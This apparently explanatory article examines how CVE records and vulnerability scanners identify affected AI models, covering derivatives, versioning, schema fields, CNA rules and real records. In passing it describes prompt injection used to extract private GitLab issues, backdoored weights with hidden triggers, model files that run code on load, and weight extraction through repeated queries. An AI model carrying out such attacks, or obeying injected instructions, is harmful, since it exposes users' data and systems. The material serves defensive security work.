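# Identifying affected AI models in vulnerability records

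## How a vulnerability record is matched to a product, and why models are hard to match

A vulnerability record is a public catalogue entry that describes one security flaw and lists the products that have it. Anyone who runs one of those products can look up the record and learn that they need an update. For ordinary software, a program does most of this checking by comparing the names and versions in the record with a list of the software on a machine. AI models are hard to match this way because one model may circulate under dozens of names, its contents may change while its name stays the same, and other people build new models from it that may or may not have the same flaw.

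The Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, which dates from 1999, maintains the main catalogue of vulnerabilities. The catalogue holds one record for each vulnerability, according to ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency. Each record is a structured text file with an identifier such as CVE-2022-24434. The program requires the record's author to give the identifier, the product, the affected versions and a public reference, but much else is optional.

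Vulnerability records are written by CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs), organisations that the CVE Program authorises to assign identifiers and publish records. Many are suppliers writing about their own products, but the program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) also allow researchers, national response teams and bug bounty companies to hold the role. The CNA with the closest claim to the product, often its supplier, gets the first chance to assign an identifier. If the flaw is already public and that CNA declines or does not answer within 72 hours, a supervising body called a Root decides whether a vulnerability exists and, if so, directs another CNA to assign the identifier. The product name in a record may therefore come from the product's supplier or from an outsider.

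The CVE rules forbid CNAs to decide whether to assign an identifier solely by the type of technology, and they mention artificial intelligence by name, so AI is not excluded. The rules also require products that are vulnerable because they share the same code to share one CVE identifier. A single record may therefore have to cover many copies and derivatives of a model.

### From record to match

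There are too many vulnerability records for anyone to read them all. Gamblin (2026), in *CVE 2026 Half-Year Forecast Update*, projected 65,632 new records for the year, about 50% more than the 43,757 that FIRST, an association of security response teams, had forecast in February. Organisations use scanners to check the records, and the documentation for Anchore's *Grype*, an open-source scanner, describes how one works.

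The scanner first builds an inventory by examining a disk or a software image, or loads one from a bill of materials, a machine-readable parts list. Suppose the inventory contains version 4.17.20 of lodash, a JavaScript library from the npm registry. The scanner searches its database for vulnerabilities listed under the npm registry and the name lodash. Each result includes a range of affected versions, perhaps "at least 1.2.0 and below 1.3.5", and the scanner checks whether 4.17.20 falls inside it. If it does, and no other entry exempts that version, the scanner reports a match.

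The lookup depends on an identifier, usually a package URL or a CPE name (two formats for product names that machines can compare). If a product doesn't come from a package registry that the scanner Grype supports, Grype falls back on CPE. Anchore's *Supported package ecosystems* warns that matching by CPE may produce false positives.

A matching tool can report a flaw that a product does not have, which is a false match, or fail to report one that it does have, which is a missed match. Researchers measure missed matches by recall, the share of real matches that the tool finds.

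Both errors are common even under good conditions. *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems* (Mandl, Mandl and colleagues, 2026) compares five tools and lookup services on 1,000 known pairings of a vulnerability with a package version. The scanner Trivy found 961 of the pairings, while Sonatype's OSS Index found 614. The GitHub Advisory Database found 948 but also returned 931 findings that were not in the reference set, some of which may be real vulnerabilities that the reference database lacked. The test was about as easy as a scanner will get, because it used popular packages from four well-run registries and excluded pre-release and development versions.

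A scanner can also get the name and version right and still raise a useless alert. Zhou, Dacier and Konstantinou (2025), in *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management*, generated accurate inventories for open-source projects and checked scanner alerts by hand. In that sample, 92.0% of the alerts were false positives, mainly because the project never called the flawed code. Better identifiers would not fix this. They help establish which product is in use, and only then can someone assess whether a flaw matters in a particular setting.

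Missed matches are harder to notice. Rosso, Jaffar and colleagues (2025), in *A Practical Solution to Systematically Monitor Inconsistencies in SBOM-based Vulnerability Scanners*, ran seven scanners on 16 test inventories. One inventory listed a vulnerable component with no identifier string. One scanner found the vulnerability anyway, two printed a warning, and the other four gave no sign that they had skipped anything. Another inventory had a package URL without a version. Four scanners missed the expected vulnerability, although two of them found it once the researchers filled in a separate version field. Some developers have since changed their tools, but an empty report still means only that nothing matched. This matters for models, whose identifiers and version numbers are often missing.

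### What a model consists of

Running an AI model takes several parts, though people speak of it as one thing. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, billions of them in a large language model. The architecture is the design of the network, and code implements it. The tokenizer cuts text into the units that the network processes. A configuration file holds settings such as the number of layers. The file format used to store the weights also affects security. Python's pickle format, which the PyTorch framework has long used, allows a file to run arbitrary code when somebody loads it.

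A flaw can be in any of these parts. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) studied 16,977 models on Hugging Face, the dominant site for sharing models, that a security database had flagged. The flags cover malicious code inside weight files, hidden changes to the architecture that make a model misbehave in response to a trigger, and unsafe operations that take effect while the model runs. The paper also cites work on malicious configurations, which run code at loading time without changing the model file, so the weights may be sound. TAIBOM, a scheme for documenting AI systems, therefore gives separate versions and signatures to the training code, the code that runs the model, the weights and the configuration (*TAIBOM*, 2025), but most model names don't distinguish between these parts.

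Models reach their users in two main ways. A developer can publish the weights for download, usually in a repository on a site like Hugging Face, or keep them and sell access to a hosted model over the internet. Anyone who has the weights can make further models from them, called derivatives:

- A fine-tune is the result of training an existing model further on new data, which changes some or all of its weights.
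- An adapter is a small set of extra weights that someone trains while leaving most of the original untouched. It does nothing without the original.
- A quantized copy stores the weights at lower precision. Seven billion weights at 16 bits each take up 14 gigabytes, and at 4 bits about 3.5.
- A merge combines the weights of two or more models into one set, for instance by averaging them.

Most available models are derivatives of other models. Ajibode, Bangash and colleagues traced 52,227 language models to 299 base models, about 175 per base (*Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face*, 2024).

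A small fictional family will serve as the example from here on. The company ExampleLab publishes a model, and four others come from it.

| Member of the family | Publisher | How it came about |
|---|---|---|
| ExampleLab/Base-7B | ExampleLab | The original, with seven billion weights to download |
| NotesBot-7B | A medical software firm | A fine-tune of Base-7B on clinical notes |
| NotesBot-7B-4bit | A hobbyist | A 4-bit quantized copy of that fine-tune |
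| Harbor-7B | An anonymous account | A merge of Base-7B with an unrelated model |
| base-latest | ExampleLab | A name in ExampleLab's hosted service, which the company points at whichever Base model it currently recommends |

### Three assumptions that models break

The scanner's procedure relies on each product having one name, each version having fixed contents, and versions having an order. Ordinary software sometimes fails to meet each of these conditions. At a forum of the CVE Program (2026), Aubrey Olandt of the software company Red Hat described inconsistent names and incomplete identifiers as a continuing obstacle to connecting vulnerabilities with the products that contain them. Models usually fail to meet all three conditions.

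Model names are unreliable identifiers. Hugging Face lets publishers call a repository what they like, and Ajibode and colleagues counted 148 different naming practices. Only 17% of the derivatives had a word in their name for how the original had been changed, such as fine-tuning or quantization. Different names don't reliably indicate different models either. For example, Ajibode and colleagues found two repositories from one publisher, test_classifier and emotion_text_classifier, with the same base model and nearly identical configurations. In the ExampleLab family, a search for "Base-7B" would find only one row of the table. It would miss NotesBot and Harbor, which descend from the same weights but have unrelated names.

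A model's contents can also change while its name stays the same. Hugging Face has no official version mechanism for models, and Ajibode and colleagues found that 40.87% of changes to weight files appeared in neither the version part of the model's name nor its documentation. Someone who downloaded "Base-7B" in March may have different files from someone who downloaded it in June. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) notes that open weights make stable versions possible but don't guarantee them, since a publisher can update or withdraw a model.

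The model behind an alias such as base-latest is meant to change. According to *LLM Code Smells* (2026), the weights, prompts and safety filters behind an alias can all change without notice to the user. *Silent Updates* (2026) found that only two of nine providers publish a central list of which dated model each alias currently stands for.

*Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (Nakajima and Mizuno, 2026) distinguishes 23 model versions, identifying each by a dated name in the provider's service or by a repository plus its revision hash, a string of characters that identifies the exact contents of the repository at one moment. It excludes aliases. This is good practice for a study, but a scanner has to work with whatever name the user wrote down, which may well be an alias.

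The assumption that versions have an order gets less attention than the other two, but without it a tool cannot tell which versions are "below 1.3.5". Most registries rely on semantic versioning, in which a version consists of a major, a minor and a patch number, compared from left to right. *Securing the AI Agent* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI projects routinely depart from this. Llama.cpp, a popular program for running models, labels its releases with build numbers like b7824. Other projects ship development snapshots such as 2.3.dev, or a "latest" tag that moves with every release. A tool that expects semantic versions will either stop with an error or, worse, continue and compare these versions incorrectly.

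A tool that compares build labels as plain text will place b999 after b7824, because 9 comes after 7, although build 999 is far older. If the record covers everything before b7824, the tool wrongly excludes build 999, which is a missed match. Development snapshots can cause both false and missed matches. Under semantic versioning, a pre-release counts as lower than the final release, so a record for "everything below 2.3" includes even a 2.3 snapshot made after the developers fixed the flaw, which is a false match. If the flaw was introduced during work on 2.3 and the record begins at 2.3, the same ordering excludes snapshots that contain the flaw. Mandl and colleagues add that tools differ on whether they count pre-releases at all.

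Some of these problems can be solved with work. Build numbers rise over time, and Yang and colleagues' scanner normalises irregular versions before comparing them. Normalising doesn't help with "latest", which can't be ordered until somebody finds out which version it pointed to at the time.

These cases concern the software that runs models. Versions of the models themselves are even harder to put in order. A revision hash such as a4e59da5 identifies a model's files exactly, but finding out which of two hashes is older requires checking the repository's history. Nakajima and Mizuno ordered their 23 versions by date, using the repository's creation date for Meta's and Alibaba's models. Within each vendor, the dates agreed with the version numbers, so large developers seem to number their flagship releases sensibly. Version numbers are much less informative across Hugging Face as a whole.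 Ajibode and colleagues compared models whose names marked a major new version with those whose names marked a minor one, and found no statistically significant difference in the kinds of change involved. They suspect that publishers often pick the numbers arbitrarily.

A model and its derivatives form a branching graph, so a range like "all versions before the fix", which assumes a single sequence of versions, does not fit them. NotesBot-7B is derived from Base-7B but is not a later version of it, and ExampleLab may release a corrected Base-7B next month without NotesBot-7B ever receiving the fix.

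Suppose a CNA publishes a record of a flaw in ExampleLab/Base-7B, and we need to know which of the five ExampleLab models in the table the record covers. A scanner that matches by name will report only the first, while one that reports every descendant risks a great many false matches. A real case suggests that neither rule is right. Nguyen and colleagues describe lxyuan/distilbert-student, a sentiment-analysis model with more than 655,000 downloads, which the security database had flagged because its pickle file could run code when loaded. They found 24 models fine-tuned from it, at least some of which had inherited the unsafe format.

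## The product and version fields of a CVE record

The `affected` block of a CVE record names the products that have the flaw. Two documents govern its contents: the CVE Record Format, a technical schema that defines the fields, and the CNA Operational Rules, which specify when CNAs should publish a record and what to put in it. According to the CVE Program's *CVE Record Format* page, a working group maintains the schema and the program's Board has the final say on changes. Version 5.2.0 of the schema came out in October 2025 and was still the newest in May 2026.

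### The fields of a product entry

The `affected` block contains one or more product entries, each of which needs a name and some version information. A CNA can give the name as a vendor and product, which suits commercial software, as a package collection and package name, which suits open-source software, or as both. The table shows how a CNA might fill in an entry for a flaw in the tokenizer of ExampleLab/Base-7B.

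| Field | What goes in it | Possible value for Base-7B |
|---|---|---|
| `vendor` | The person or organisation that makes or maintains the product | ExampleLab |
| `product` | The product's name | Base-7B |
| `collectionURL` | The web address of a package collection | Hugging Face's address |
| `packageName` | The package's name within that collection | ExampleLab/Base-7B |
| `packageURL` | A package URL without a version | pkg:huggingface/ExampleLab/Base-7B |
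| `repo` | The web address of the source repository | The address of the model's repository |
| `modules` | The components or features that have the flaw | tokenizer |
| `platforms` | The environments to which the entry applies | Left out, which means all of them |
| `defaultStatus` | The status of versions that the entry doesn't list | unknown |
| `versions` | Single versions or ranges, each with a status | 1.2.0 up to 3.0.0, affected |

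The name fields take free text, which limits their use. In *Supporting Package URLs in CVE*, the proposal behind the `packageURL` field, Brinker argues that vendor and product names help human readers but are of little value for automatic matching, because nothing makes a CNA and a user choose the same words. The collection and package fields are not much stricter. For models, the format also allows the publisher's account in either the vendor field or the package field. One CNA may give the vendor as ExampleLab and the package as Base-7B, while another gives the package as ExampleLab/Base-7B. A tool that only compares text will treat these as different packages.

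Package URLs should reduce this problem, because each registry has rules for how to write them. But the field is optional, and a CNA that uses it must still fill in one of the older pairs of names. Brinker also warns of a new kind of missed match, in which a user searches by CPE name and may not find a record that identifies the product by package URL.

Package URLs can normally end in a version, but the CVE Program prohibits this in CVE records because the version could conflict with the `versions` field, according to its *CVE Record Format version 5.2.0* release notes. For a model on Hugging Face, a CNA must therefore put the revision hash in `versions`. The schema checks only that the package URL field contains a valid address. According to a note in the CVE Program's development history, enforcing the ban is left to CVE Services, the system through which CNAs submit records. Programs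 that read records should still be able to handle package URLs that include a version.

A CNA can use the `modules` field to name the affected part of a model, and another field to list individual files. This could help the makers of derivatives, who often keep some parts of the original model and replace others. If the firm behind NotesBot-7B replaced ExampleLab's tokenizer with its own, a record that names the tokenizer gives the firm good reason to think its model is unaffected. But the `modules` field has no fixed vocabulary, so a person will probably have to read it.

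The CVE Program's schema has no field meant for the base model of a derivative, and a CNA cannot add one to a product entry because version 5.2.0 of the schema rejects unknown fields there. The schema does allow custom fields elsewhere in the CNA's part of the record if their names begin with `x_`. A CNA could record a model's lineage in one, but scanner developers would have no reason to support it.

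CNAs also struggle with the existing fields. The CVE Program's *CNA Fall Technical Workshop Meeting Summaries* (2025) report that participants considered `affected` possibly the most critical part of a record, but also the most misunderstood, and complained that it is used inconsistently. At the same workshop, Jerry Gamblin, who tracks the completeness of records, said that over 85% of CNAs provide full severity scores and weakness types, but fewer provide software identifiers.

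### Computing the status of one version

Suppose ExampleLab gives its releases of Base-7B semantic version numbers. Release 1.2.0 introduces a flaw in the tokenizer, and 1.4.1 fixes it. Release 2.0.0, which ExampleLab built from older files, brings the flaw back, and 2.0.2 fixes it again. A CNA that has checked nothing before 1.2.0 or from 3.0.0 onwards could write:

```json
"defaultStatus": "unknown",
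"versions": [
  {
    "version": "1.2.0",
    "lessThan": "3.0.0",
    "versionType": "semver",
    "status": "affected",
    "changes": [
      {"at": "1.4.1", "status": "unaffected"},
      {"at": "2.0.0", "status": "affected"},
      {"at": "2.0.2", "status": "unaffected"}
    ]
  }
]
```

The range starts at `version` and stops just before `lessThan`. The `versionType` field names the rule for putting versions in order, and `changes` lists the points at which the status switches. The CVE Program's guide to these fields sets out how to find the status of a release:

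1. Go through the items in `versions`. An item for a single version matches only that version. A range matches if the release is at or above `version` and below `lessThan`. (Some ranges use `lessThanOrEqual` instead, which includes the end point.)
2. If a range matches, start with its status. Sort the changes from lowest to highest and apply each one whose `at` value is no higher than the release. The status after the last of these is the answer.
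3. If nothing matches, use `defaultStatus`. If the CNA left that out, the status is unknown.

Take release 2.0.1. It lies between 1.2.0 and 3.0.0, so the range matches and the status starts as affected. The change at 1.4.1 turns it to unaffected, and the change at 2.0.0 turns it back. The change at 2.0.2 doesn't apply, because 2.0.1 is lower. Release 2.0.1 is therefore affected. The same steps give these results for other releases:

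| Release | In the range? | Changes that apply | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1.0 | No | None | Unknown |
| 1.3.0 | Yes | None | Affected |
| 1.4.1 | Yes | 1.4.1 | Unaffected |
| 2.0.1 | Yes | 1.4.1 and 2.0.0 | Affected |
| 2.0.2 | Yes | All three | Unaffected |
| 3.0.0 | No | None | Unknown |

Releases 1.1.0 and 3.0.0 get their status from the default alone. If the CNA had set it to "unaffected", the record would have listed both as unaffected. Under the CVE Program's guide, the record's author chooses the default. A researcher who has tested a few versions can leave the rest unknown, while a supplier that knows exactly which versions have the flaw can declare the others unaffected. *The semantics of CPE are insufficiently defined* (zmanion, 2024) reproduces an entry from CVE-2024-0229 in which Red Hat instead set the package's default to "affected", with a separate range that starts at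 one particular build.

Vulnogram, which workshop participants named as their main tool for creating records, makes this choice riskier. It treats unlisted versions as not affected unless the CNA picks another option, according to the CVE Program's *Using Vulnogram with CVE Services* (2025). The record format's own default is "unknown". A researcher who tests two versions of a model and overlooks the setting will therefore mark all the others as unaffected. Someone who reads the record later can't tell whether the researcher investigated those versions or just left the setting unchanged.

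The default status also applies only to products that have an entry. If the record lists only Base-7B, NotesBot-7B has no status, which is different from being listed as "unknown".

### Putting model versions in order

The example worked because ExampleLab numbered its releases, which many model publishers don't do. For their models, a CNA can set `versionType` to `custom`, which means that the supplier has its own ordering. The guide discourages this because a program can't evaluate a `custom` version range.

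The `git` type is more promising for open models, because Hugging Face keeps each model in a Git repository. Git stores a project's history as commits, each with its own hash and a link to the commit before it. In a `git` range, commit A is lower than commit B if A is an ancestor of B, meaning B builds on A directly or through other commits.

Suppose the main history of Base-7B consists of commits a1, b2, c3 and d4, in that order, and that b2 introduced the flaw and d4 fixed it. Commit c3 is affected because it comes after b2 and does not include the fix. If ExampleLab also keeps a side branch that splits off at b2 and contains a single commit, e5, that commit is affected for the same reason. Comparing dates would wrongly clear e5 if ExampleLab made it a month after the fix.

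A tool needs the repository's history to run this procedure, so the CNA has to give the repository's address in the `repo` field. If ExampleLab deletes the repository, only someone with a copy of the history can work out the status of an unlisted commit. A CNA can remove the need for the history by listing each affected revision as a single version, but every other revision then gets the default status.

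Git ordering also applies only within a single repository. The firm that made NotesBot-7B downloaded ExampleLab's files, trained the model further and uploaded the result to a new repository with its own history. No commit there descends from b2, so a range for Base-7B can't cover NotesBot.

For a hosted model with an alias like base-latest, a date may be the only useful information, for example "between 3 and 19 March". The CNA rules mention dates as one way to identify an affected product, but a product entry has no date field. A CNA could write the period as a `custom` range, which tools can't evaluate, or describe it in the record's prose, where a person might find it. If the provider publishes dated snapshots, the CNA can at least list those as single versions.

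### Which flaws get a record, and which products it must name

Version 4.2.0 of the CVE Program's CNA Operational Rules took effect on 25 August 2026. The rules use "must" for what a CNA is required to do, "should" for recommendations and "may" for free choices. Much of what matters for models is only recommended.

Under rule 4.2.3, CNAs can't refuse an identifier solely because a flaw is in an AI system, but they can still conclude that the flaw isn't a vulnerability. The program defines a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that violate a security policy. Rule 4.1.6 advises against counting the ability to get around "inherently imperfect detection" as a vulnerability. A CNA might well apply that to a prompt that gets past a model's safety filter, although the rule doesn't mention such filters.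 If a CNA can't decide whether a flaw is a vulnerability after a good-faith effort, the rules recommend that it assign an identifier.

A CNA must also decide which product has the flaw. Attackers can sometimes reconstruct a model's weights by sending it many queries. NVIDIA argues that this weakness is in the application or service that allowed unrestricted queries, because the model itself is working normally. A CNA that agrees would name ExampleLab's hosted service in the record and leave out Base-7B. A firm that runs its own service on the downloaded weights could have the same weakness but find no match when it searches for Base-7B.

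Under rule 4.1.8, a CNA may treat a product that someone has modified to make it malicious, for instance by adding a backdoor, as a vulnerability. Under rule 4.1.7, it must not treat general-purpose malicious code as one. If the anonymous account behind Harbor-7B had hidden a trigger in the merged weights, Harbor would plausibly qualify as a modified product, and the record should name Harbor rather than Base-7B, which is harmless. If the account had instead uploaded a file that was disguised as a model and stole passwords when loaded, a CNA would have good grounds to call it ordinary malware and refuse to assign an identifier. Rule 4.1.8 permits an identifier but doesn't require one, so two CNAs could treat the same backdoored model differently and both follow the rules.

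Once a CNA decides to publish, rules 5.1.2 to 5.1.6 cover the product details. The record must identify at least one product, using information such as supplier and product names, versions and dates. At least one product must have the status "affected" or "unknown". The record should also identify fixed versions. The CNA should replace "unknown" with a definite status within a reasonable time, but may keep "unknown" permanently for a product that it suspects is affected but hasn't investigated.

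A record can comply fully with these requirements while listing Base-7B and none of its derivatives. Rule 5.1.2 requires products, versions and components only "to the degree necessary to uniquely identify the Vulnerability", and one well-described product is often enough to distinguish a flaw from others. A CNA could use the permanent "unknown" status to list NotesBot and Harbor as possibly affected without testing them, but it doesn't have to.

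Other rules also tend to keep derivatives out of records. If the medical software firm is a CNA and discovers that a flaw in NotesBot comes from Base-7B, rule 4.2.16.6 requires it to notify ExampleLab and, if ExampleLab is also a CNA, to let it assign the identifier first. The record then comes from ExampleLab, which may not know who has built on its model. Rule 4.2.10 advises against assigning identifiers to flaws in products that were never public. A hospital's private fine-tune of Base-7B will therefore rarely have its own record, and the hospital will have to trace the flaw from the base model's record.

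### Whether shared weights are shared code

A flaw in Base-7B may also be present in several related models. Under rule 4.2.13, products that share the vulnerable code get a single identifier. If they don't share it, or if the CNA isn't sure whether they do, it should assign different identifiers.

For some flaws, it is easy to tell whether two models share the affected code. If Base-7B comes with a Python script that has a bug, and NotesBot-7B includes a copy of the script, the two products share code in the ordinary sense. The case is nearly as clear if NotesBot-7B includes an unchanged copy of Base-7B's tokenizer or configuration file.

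The rules don't mention weights, and there are reasonable arguments for and against giving a flaw in shared weights a single name. People copy weights between products much as they copy a software library, and a flaw in the weights can be copied with them. If the aim is to give one flaw one name, it shouldn't matter whether the flaw is in code or in weights. On the other hand, an analyst can find the same faulty function in two programs, whereas fine-tuning may change every weight slightly, leaving no identical part to find. The harmful behaviour may or may not survive fine-tuning.

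I expect a careful CNA to give some members of the family a shared identifier and others separate ones. When base-latest points at Base-7B, the service runs the same weights, so one identifier for both seems right. NotesBot-7B-4bit is a mechanical conversion of NotesBot-7B, so those two should probably share an identifier as well. Without tests, it is uncertain whether NotesBot and Harbor share the vulnerable part of Base-7B, and the rule recommends separate identifiers for uncertain cases. A single flaw in Base-7B could therefore get three identifiers: one for Base-7B and base-latest, one for NotesBot and its quantized copy, and one for Harbor.

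Because a base model can have many derivatives, separate identifiers could produce a long list of records for what users would regard as one problem. Under the rules, CNAs should explain how these identifiers relate, but they can do so in prose and references, which scanners can't easily process. With a single identifier, one record would need an entry for every affected derivative, and somebody would have to find and test them all.

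Applications that only call a model fall under rule 4.2.14, which covers products that use another product's functionality. The number of identifiers depends on whether there is a secure way to use that functionality. Suppose a scheduling application doesn't check the database commands base-latest writes before running them. The developers could have checked, so the application gets its own identifier, and so does any other application known to make the same mistake. If base-latest instead leaked other customers' data no matter how carefully an application called it, there would be no secure way to use it, and a single identifier would cover every application. An adapter, which contains none of the base model's weights and runs on top of them, arguably falls under this rule too.

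### Models that are both hosted and downloadable

The record format has a tag, `exclusively-hosted-service`, for flaws in products that run only on a provider's machines. Under rule 5.1.11.1, a CNA must use the tag when all known products in the record exist only as fully hosted services. The CNA must not use the tag if the flaw also affects products that customers run themselves. Microsoft (2024) announced that it would use the tag to show that customers don't need to take any action, and gave CVE-2024-35260 as an example.

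Base-latest is a hosted service, but the model behind it, Base-7B, is also available for download. If a bug in ExampleLab's servers lets one customer read another's prompts, downloaded copies are not affected and the CNA must apply the tag. A flaw in the weights affects both the service and the downloaded copies, so the CNA must leave the tag off. The tag applies to the whole record and can't mark base-latest alone. Customers who use only the hosted service will then see an untagged record, even though only ExampleLab can repair that service.

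The rule can also go wrong when the CNA doesn't know what a service runs. Suppose an outside researcher finds a flaw through base-latest, and ExampleLab doesn't disclose which model the alias points at. The only known product is a hosted one, so the CNA applies the tag in good faith. Firms that run downloaded copies of Base-7B may then ignore the record because it appears to concern only somebody else's servers, although their weights have the same flaw. The CNA should correct the record once somebody discovers that the alias pointed at Base-7B, but that may never happen.

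Customers may still need to act when a record has the tag. ExampleLab might fix a flaw in a hosted-only model by pointing base-latest at a corrected version, which helps everyone who uses the alias. Customers who chose a dated snapshot so that their model would not change still get the old version until they switch to a new name themselves.

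## How existing records name AI models

AI-related flaws make up a small part of the CVE catalogue. Maugeri (2025), in *AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs*, classified about 128,000 records from 2021 to 2025, using some AI agents to propose categories and others to criticise the proposals. Roughly 2,000 of the records, or about 1.57%, concerned AI. Two-thirds of these were traditional flaws in the software used to build and run models. The rest, about 0.52% of all records, were relevant to attacks on AI itself, and CNAs began to disclose more of them in 2024.

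These counts are approximate because CVE records are often short. Maugeri recommends that future studies also use the full advisories behind them. Maugeri's categories describe the type of flaw, not the type of product, so a record about an attack on a language model may have an ordinary application in its product field.

### Records that name an application

The CVE Program's record CVE-2024-3303, *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting in GitLab* (2025), describes a prompt injection vulnerability in GitLab, a platform for software development. In prompt injection, an attacker plants instructions in text that a language model will read. An attacker could use this in GitLab to extract the contents of a private issue.

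The vendor and product fields both contain "GitLab". The `versions` field has three semantic version ranges, each ending just before a fixed release: 16.0 to 17.6.5, 17.7 to 17.7.4, and 17.8 to 17.8.2. All other versions are unaffected by default. The record doesn't mention the language model behind the feature, but a GitLab administrator doesn't need to know it, because they know which release of GitLab is installed and upgrading it fixes the problem.

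CNAs were still writing prompt-injection records this way in 2026. GCVE's *CWE-1427*, a page in a European vulnerability catalogue, lists CVE records for this type of weakness. Those from August and October 2026 include another flaw in GitLab and flaws in Amazon's Strands Agents Tools, the media manager MoviePilot, and Context7, which supplies documentation to coding agents. In each case, the affected product is software that surrounds a model.

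The fields vary in quality. The MoviePilot record has a package URL, `pkg:github/jxxghp/MoviePilot`, which a scanner can look up. The Context7 record gives the vendor as "Uptash", a misspelling of Upstash, so an exact search for the company's name will miss it. Both records list all releases up to a certain version as affected and also set the default status to "affected", so any later release, even one that fixes the flaw, counts as affected until the CNA edits the record.

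### Flaws that a model file triggers

It is less obvious which product a record should name when the attack is hidden in a model. In January 2026 Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, disclosed flaws in three Python libraries that load models: NVIDIA's NeMo, Salesforce's Uni2TS, and FlexTok, from Apple and a Swiss university laboratory.

Each library reads settings from a model's files and passes them to a function in another library, Hydra. The developers expected the settings to name the parts of the model that Hydra should build, but Hydra will run any Python function that the settings name. An attacker can take a popular model, add a command to its settings and upload the result as an improved version. The command runs as soon as a victim loads the model. As of December 2025, Unit 42 had found no malicious models that did this.

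NVIDIA and Salesforce published CVE records that name their libraries. FlexTok received a code fix in June 2025, but Unit 42 gives no CVE identifier for the flaw. If none exists, a scanner that relies on CVE records can't warn anyone who still has the old code.

Naming the library makes sense here. A patched library rejects malicious settings in any model, including models that nobody has examined, while a list of malicious models would never be complete. More than 700 models on Hugging Face used the NeMo format in January 2026, and a record that listed them all would flag harmless files. But someone who knows only that they run Parakeet, a popular NVIDIA model, must find out that it depends on NeMo before they can use the record.

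The NeMo record also shows how a CNA can choose the right product and still prevent a match. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-23304* (2025) includes these values:

```json
"product": "NVIDIA NeMo Framework",
"defaultStatus": "unaffected",
"versions": [
  {
    "version": "All versions prior to 2.3.2",
    "status": "affected"
  }
]
```

A person will understand this at once, but a program that follows the CVE Program's procedure will treat the phrase as the name of a single version. Release 2.3.1 and every other vulnerable release have different names, so the program gives them the default status, "unaffected".

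At least one tracker treats the phrase as a version number. The matching rule in Alpine Linux's *CVE-2025-23304* looks for a version equal to "All versions prior to 2.3.2". The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), which adds its own product data to CVE records, corrected the entry with a range that ends just before 2.3.2, as reproduced in GCVE's *FKIE_CVE-2025-23304* (2025). Whether a scanner finds the flaw may therefore depend on which of the two records it uses.

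The Uni2TS record has a different fault. Its range, reproduced in Vulners' *CVE-2026-22584* (2026), runs from 0 up to and including 1.2.0. These look like ordinary release numbers, but the version type is `git`, which is meant for commits. NVD's range covers everything below 2.0.0, so it would include a release numbered 1.3.0, which the record's range would exclude. Sonatype's *CVE-2026-22584* (2026), an entry in a security company's database, avoids the problem by listing three releases of the Python package (1.1.0, 1.1.1 and 1.2.0), but like the other sources it doesn't list a model.

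Other records from 2026 also name the program that loads the model. CERT.hr's *CVE-2026-22807* describes a flaw in vLLM, a program for serving language models. Releases from 0.10.1 up to but not including 0.14.0 could run Python code from a model's repository when the server started. Debian's *CVE-2026-15976* describes a similar flaw in SGLang, another serving program, which could run code hidden in pickle files when it loaded weights from Hugging Face.

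Even when a record names a suitable software product, the version numbers can be hard to compare. The CVE Program's *CVE-2026-43631* (2026) lists builds b7492 to b9060 of llama.cpp as affected, with the version type `custom`, so a tool can't reliably tell which other builds fall inside the range.

### Records that name a model only in prose

CVE-2019-20634 concerns a machine learning classifier in Proofpoint Email Protection, a product that filters email. Proofpoint put the classifier's scores in message headers. An attacker could collect enough scores to train a copy of the classifier, study the copy and write malicious emails that the original would rate favourably.

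In the CVE Program's *CVE-2019-20634*, the vendor, product and version fields all contain "n/a". The description names the product, Email Protection, and gives the affected versions as "through 2019-09-08". NVD later turned this description into a CPE name for the product, with 2019-09-08 as the last affected version, according to the copy in GCVE (2020).

A date could be a sensible version for a classifier that its supplier keeps retraining, but a customer's inventory is more likely to contain the release number of the email product. If the inventory lists release 8.5, a tool that compares the first numbers will report a match because 8 is lower than 2019. It will do the same for every later release with an ordinary number.

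Two records about DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, name models, but only in their descriptions. The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-26210* (2025) attributes a cross-site scripting flaw, which lets an attacker run JavaScript in a user's browser, to "DeepSeek R1 through V3.1", but its product fields contain "n/a". The record is tagged "disputed" because some third parties regard the behaviour as intended.

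R1 and V3.1 belong to different series, although "R1 through V3.1" looks like a version range. DeepSeek released V2 in May 2024, V3 in December 2024, R1 in January 2025 and V3.1 in August 2025. By date, the range excludes V2 and the original V3. NVD nevertheless created product entries for `deepseek-r1`, `deepseek-v2` and `deepseek-v3`, as the copy in GCVE (2025) shows. NVD may have relied on the numbers in the names. V3.1 has no entry of its own, although the description mentions it.

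The record may also name the wrong product. The researcher demonstrated the flaw on a web domain of DeepSeek's chat service. A company that runs the R1 weights on its own servers doesn't use that domain, but a scanner that relies on NVD's entries could still report the company's copy of R1 as affected.

The CVE Program's *CVE-2025-63872* (December 2025) repeats the pattern. Its description attributes a scripting flaw to DeepSeek V3.2, and its product fields contain "n/a". The attack uses an SVG image, which can contain JavaScript. The model writes the image, but other software has to display it and let the script run. Many other models could write the same image, so the chat interface is probably the better product to name.

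### Whether a record should name the model

The DeepSeek records illustrate the argument in NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models*. NVIDIA wants CNAs to ask, before they name a model, whether it has failed at its intended function, inference, in a way that violates a security property, and whether the problem is specific enough to this model that an identifier would help users find and fix it. NVIDIA answers "no" to both questions in almost all cases.

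NVIDIA compares a model to a database. If an application passes a user's text to its database unchecked, an attacker can extract data with crafted queries. The database is working as designed, so the record should name the application. NVIDIA applies the same reasoning to inputs that make a model misbehave and to queries that reveal its training data. In both cases, the model is turning inputs into outputs as it always does, and the application should have controlled access or checked the queries. When a model file runs code as it loads, NVIDIA blames the file format or the framework.

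NVIDIA's second question is about usefulness. Almost any model will leak information or produce unwanted output if attackers can query it without limits. If a record named Base-7B for this reason, the model's users would learn only something that is also true of the alternatives, and they would have no update to install.

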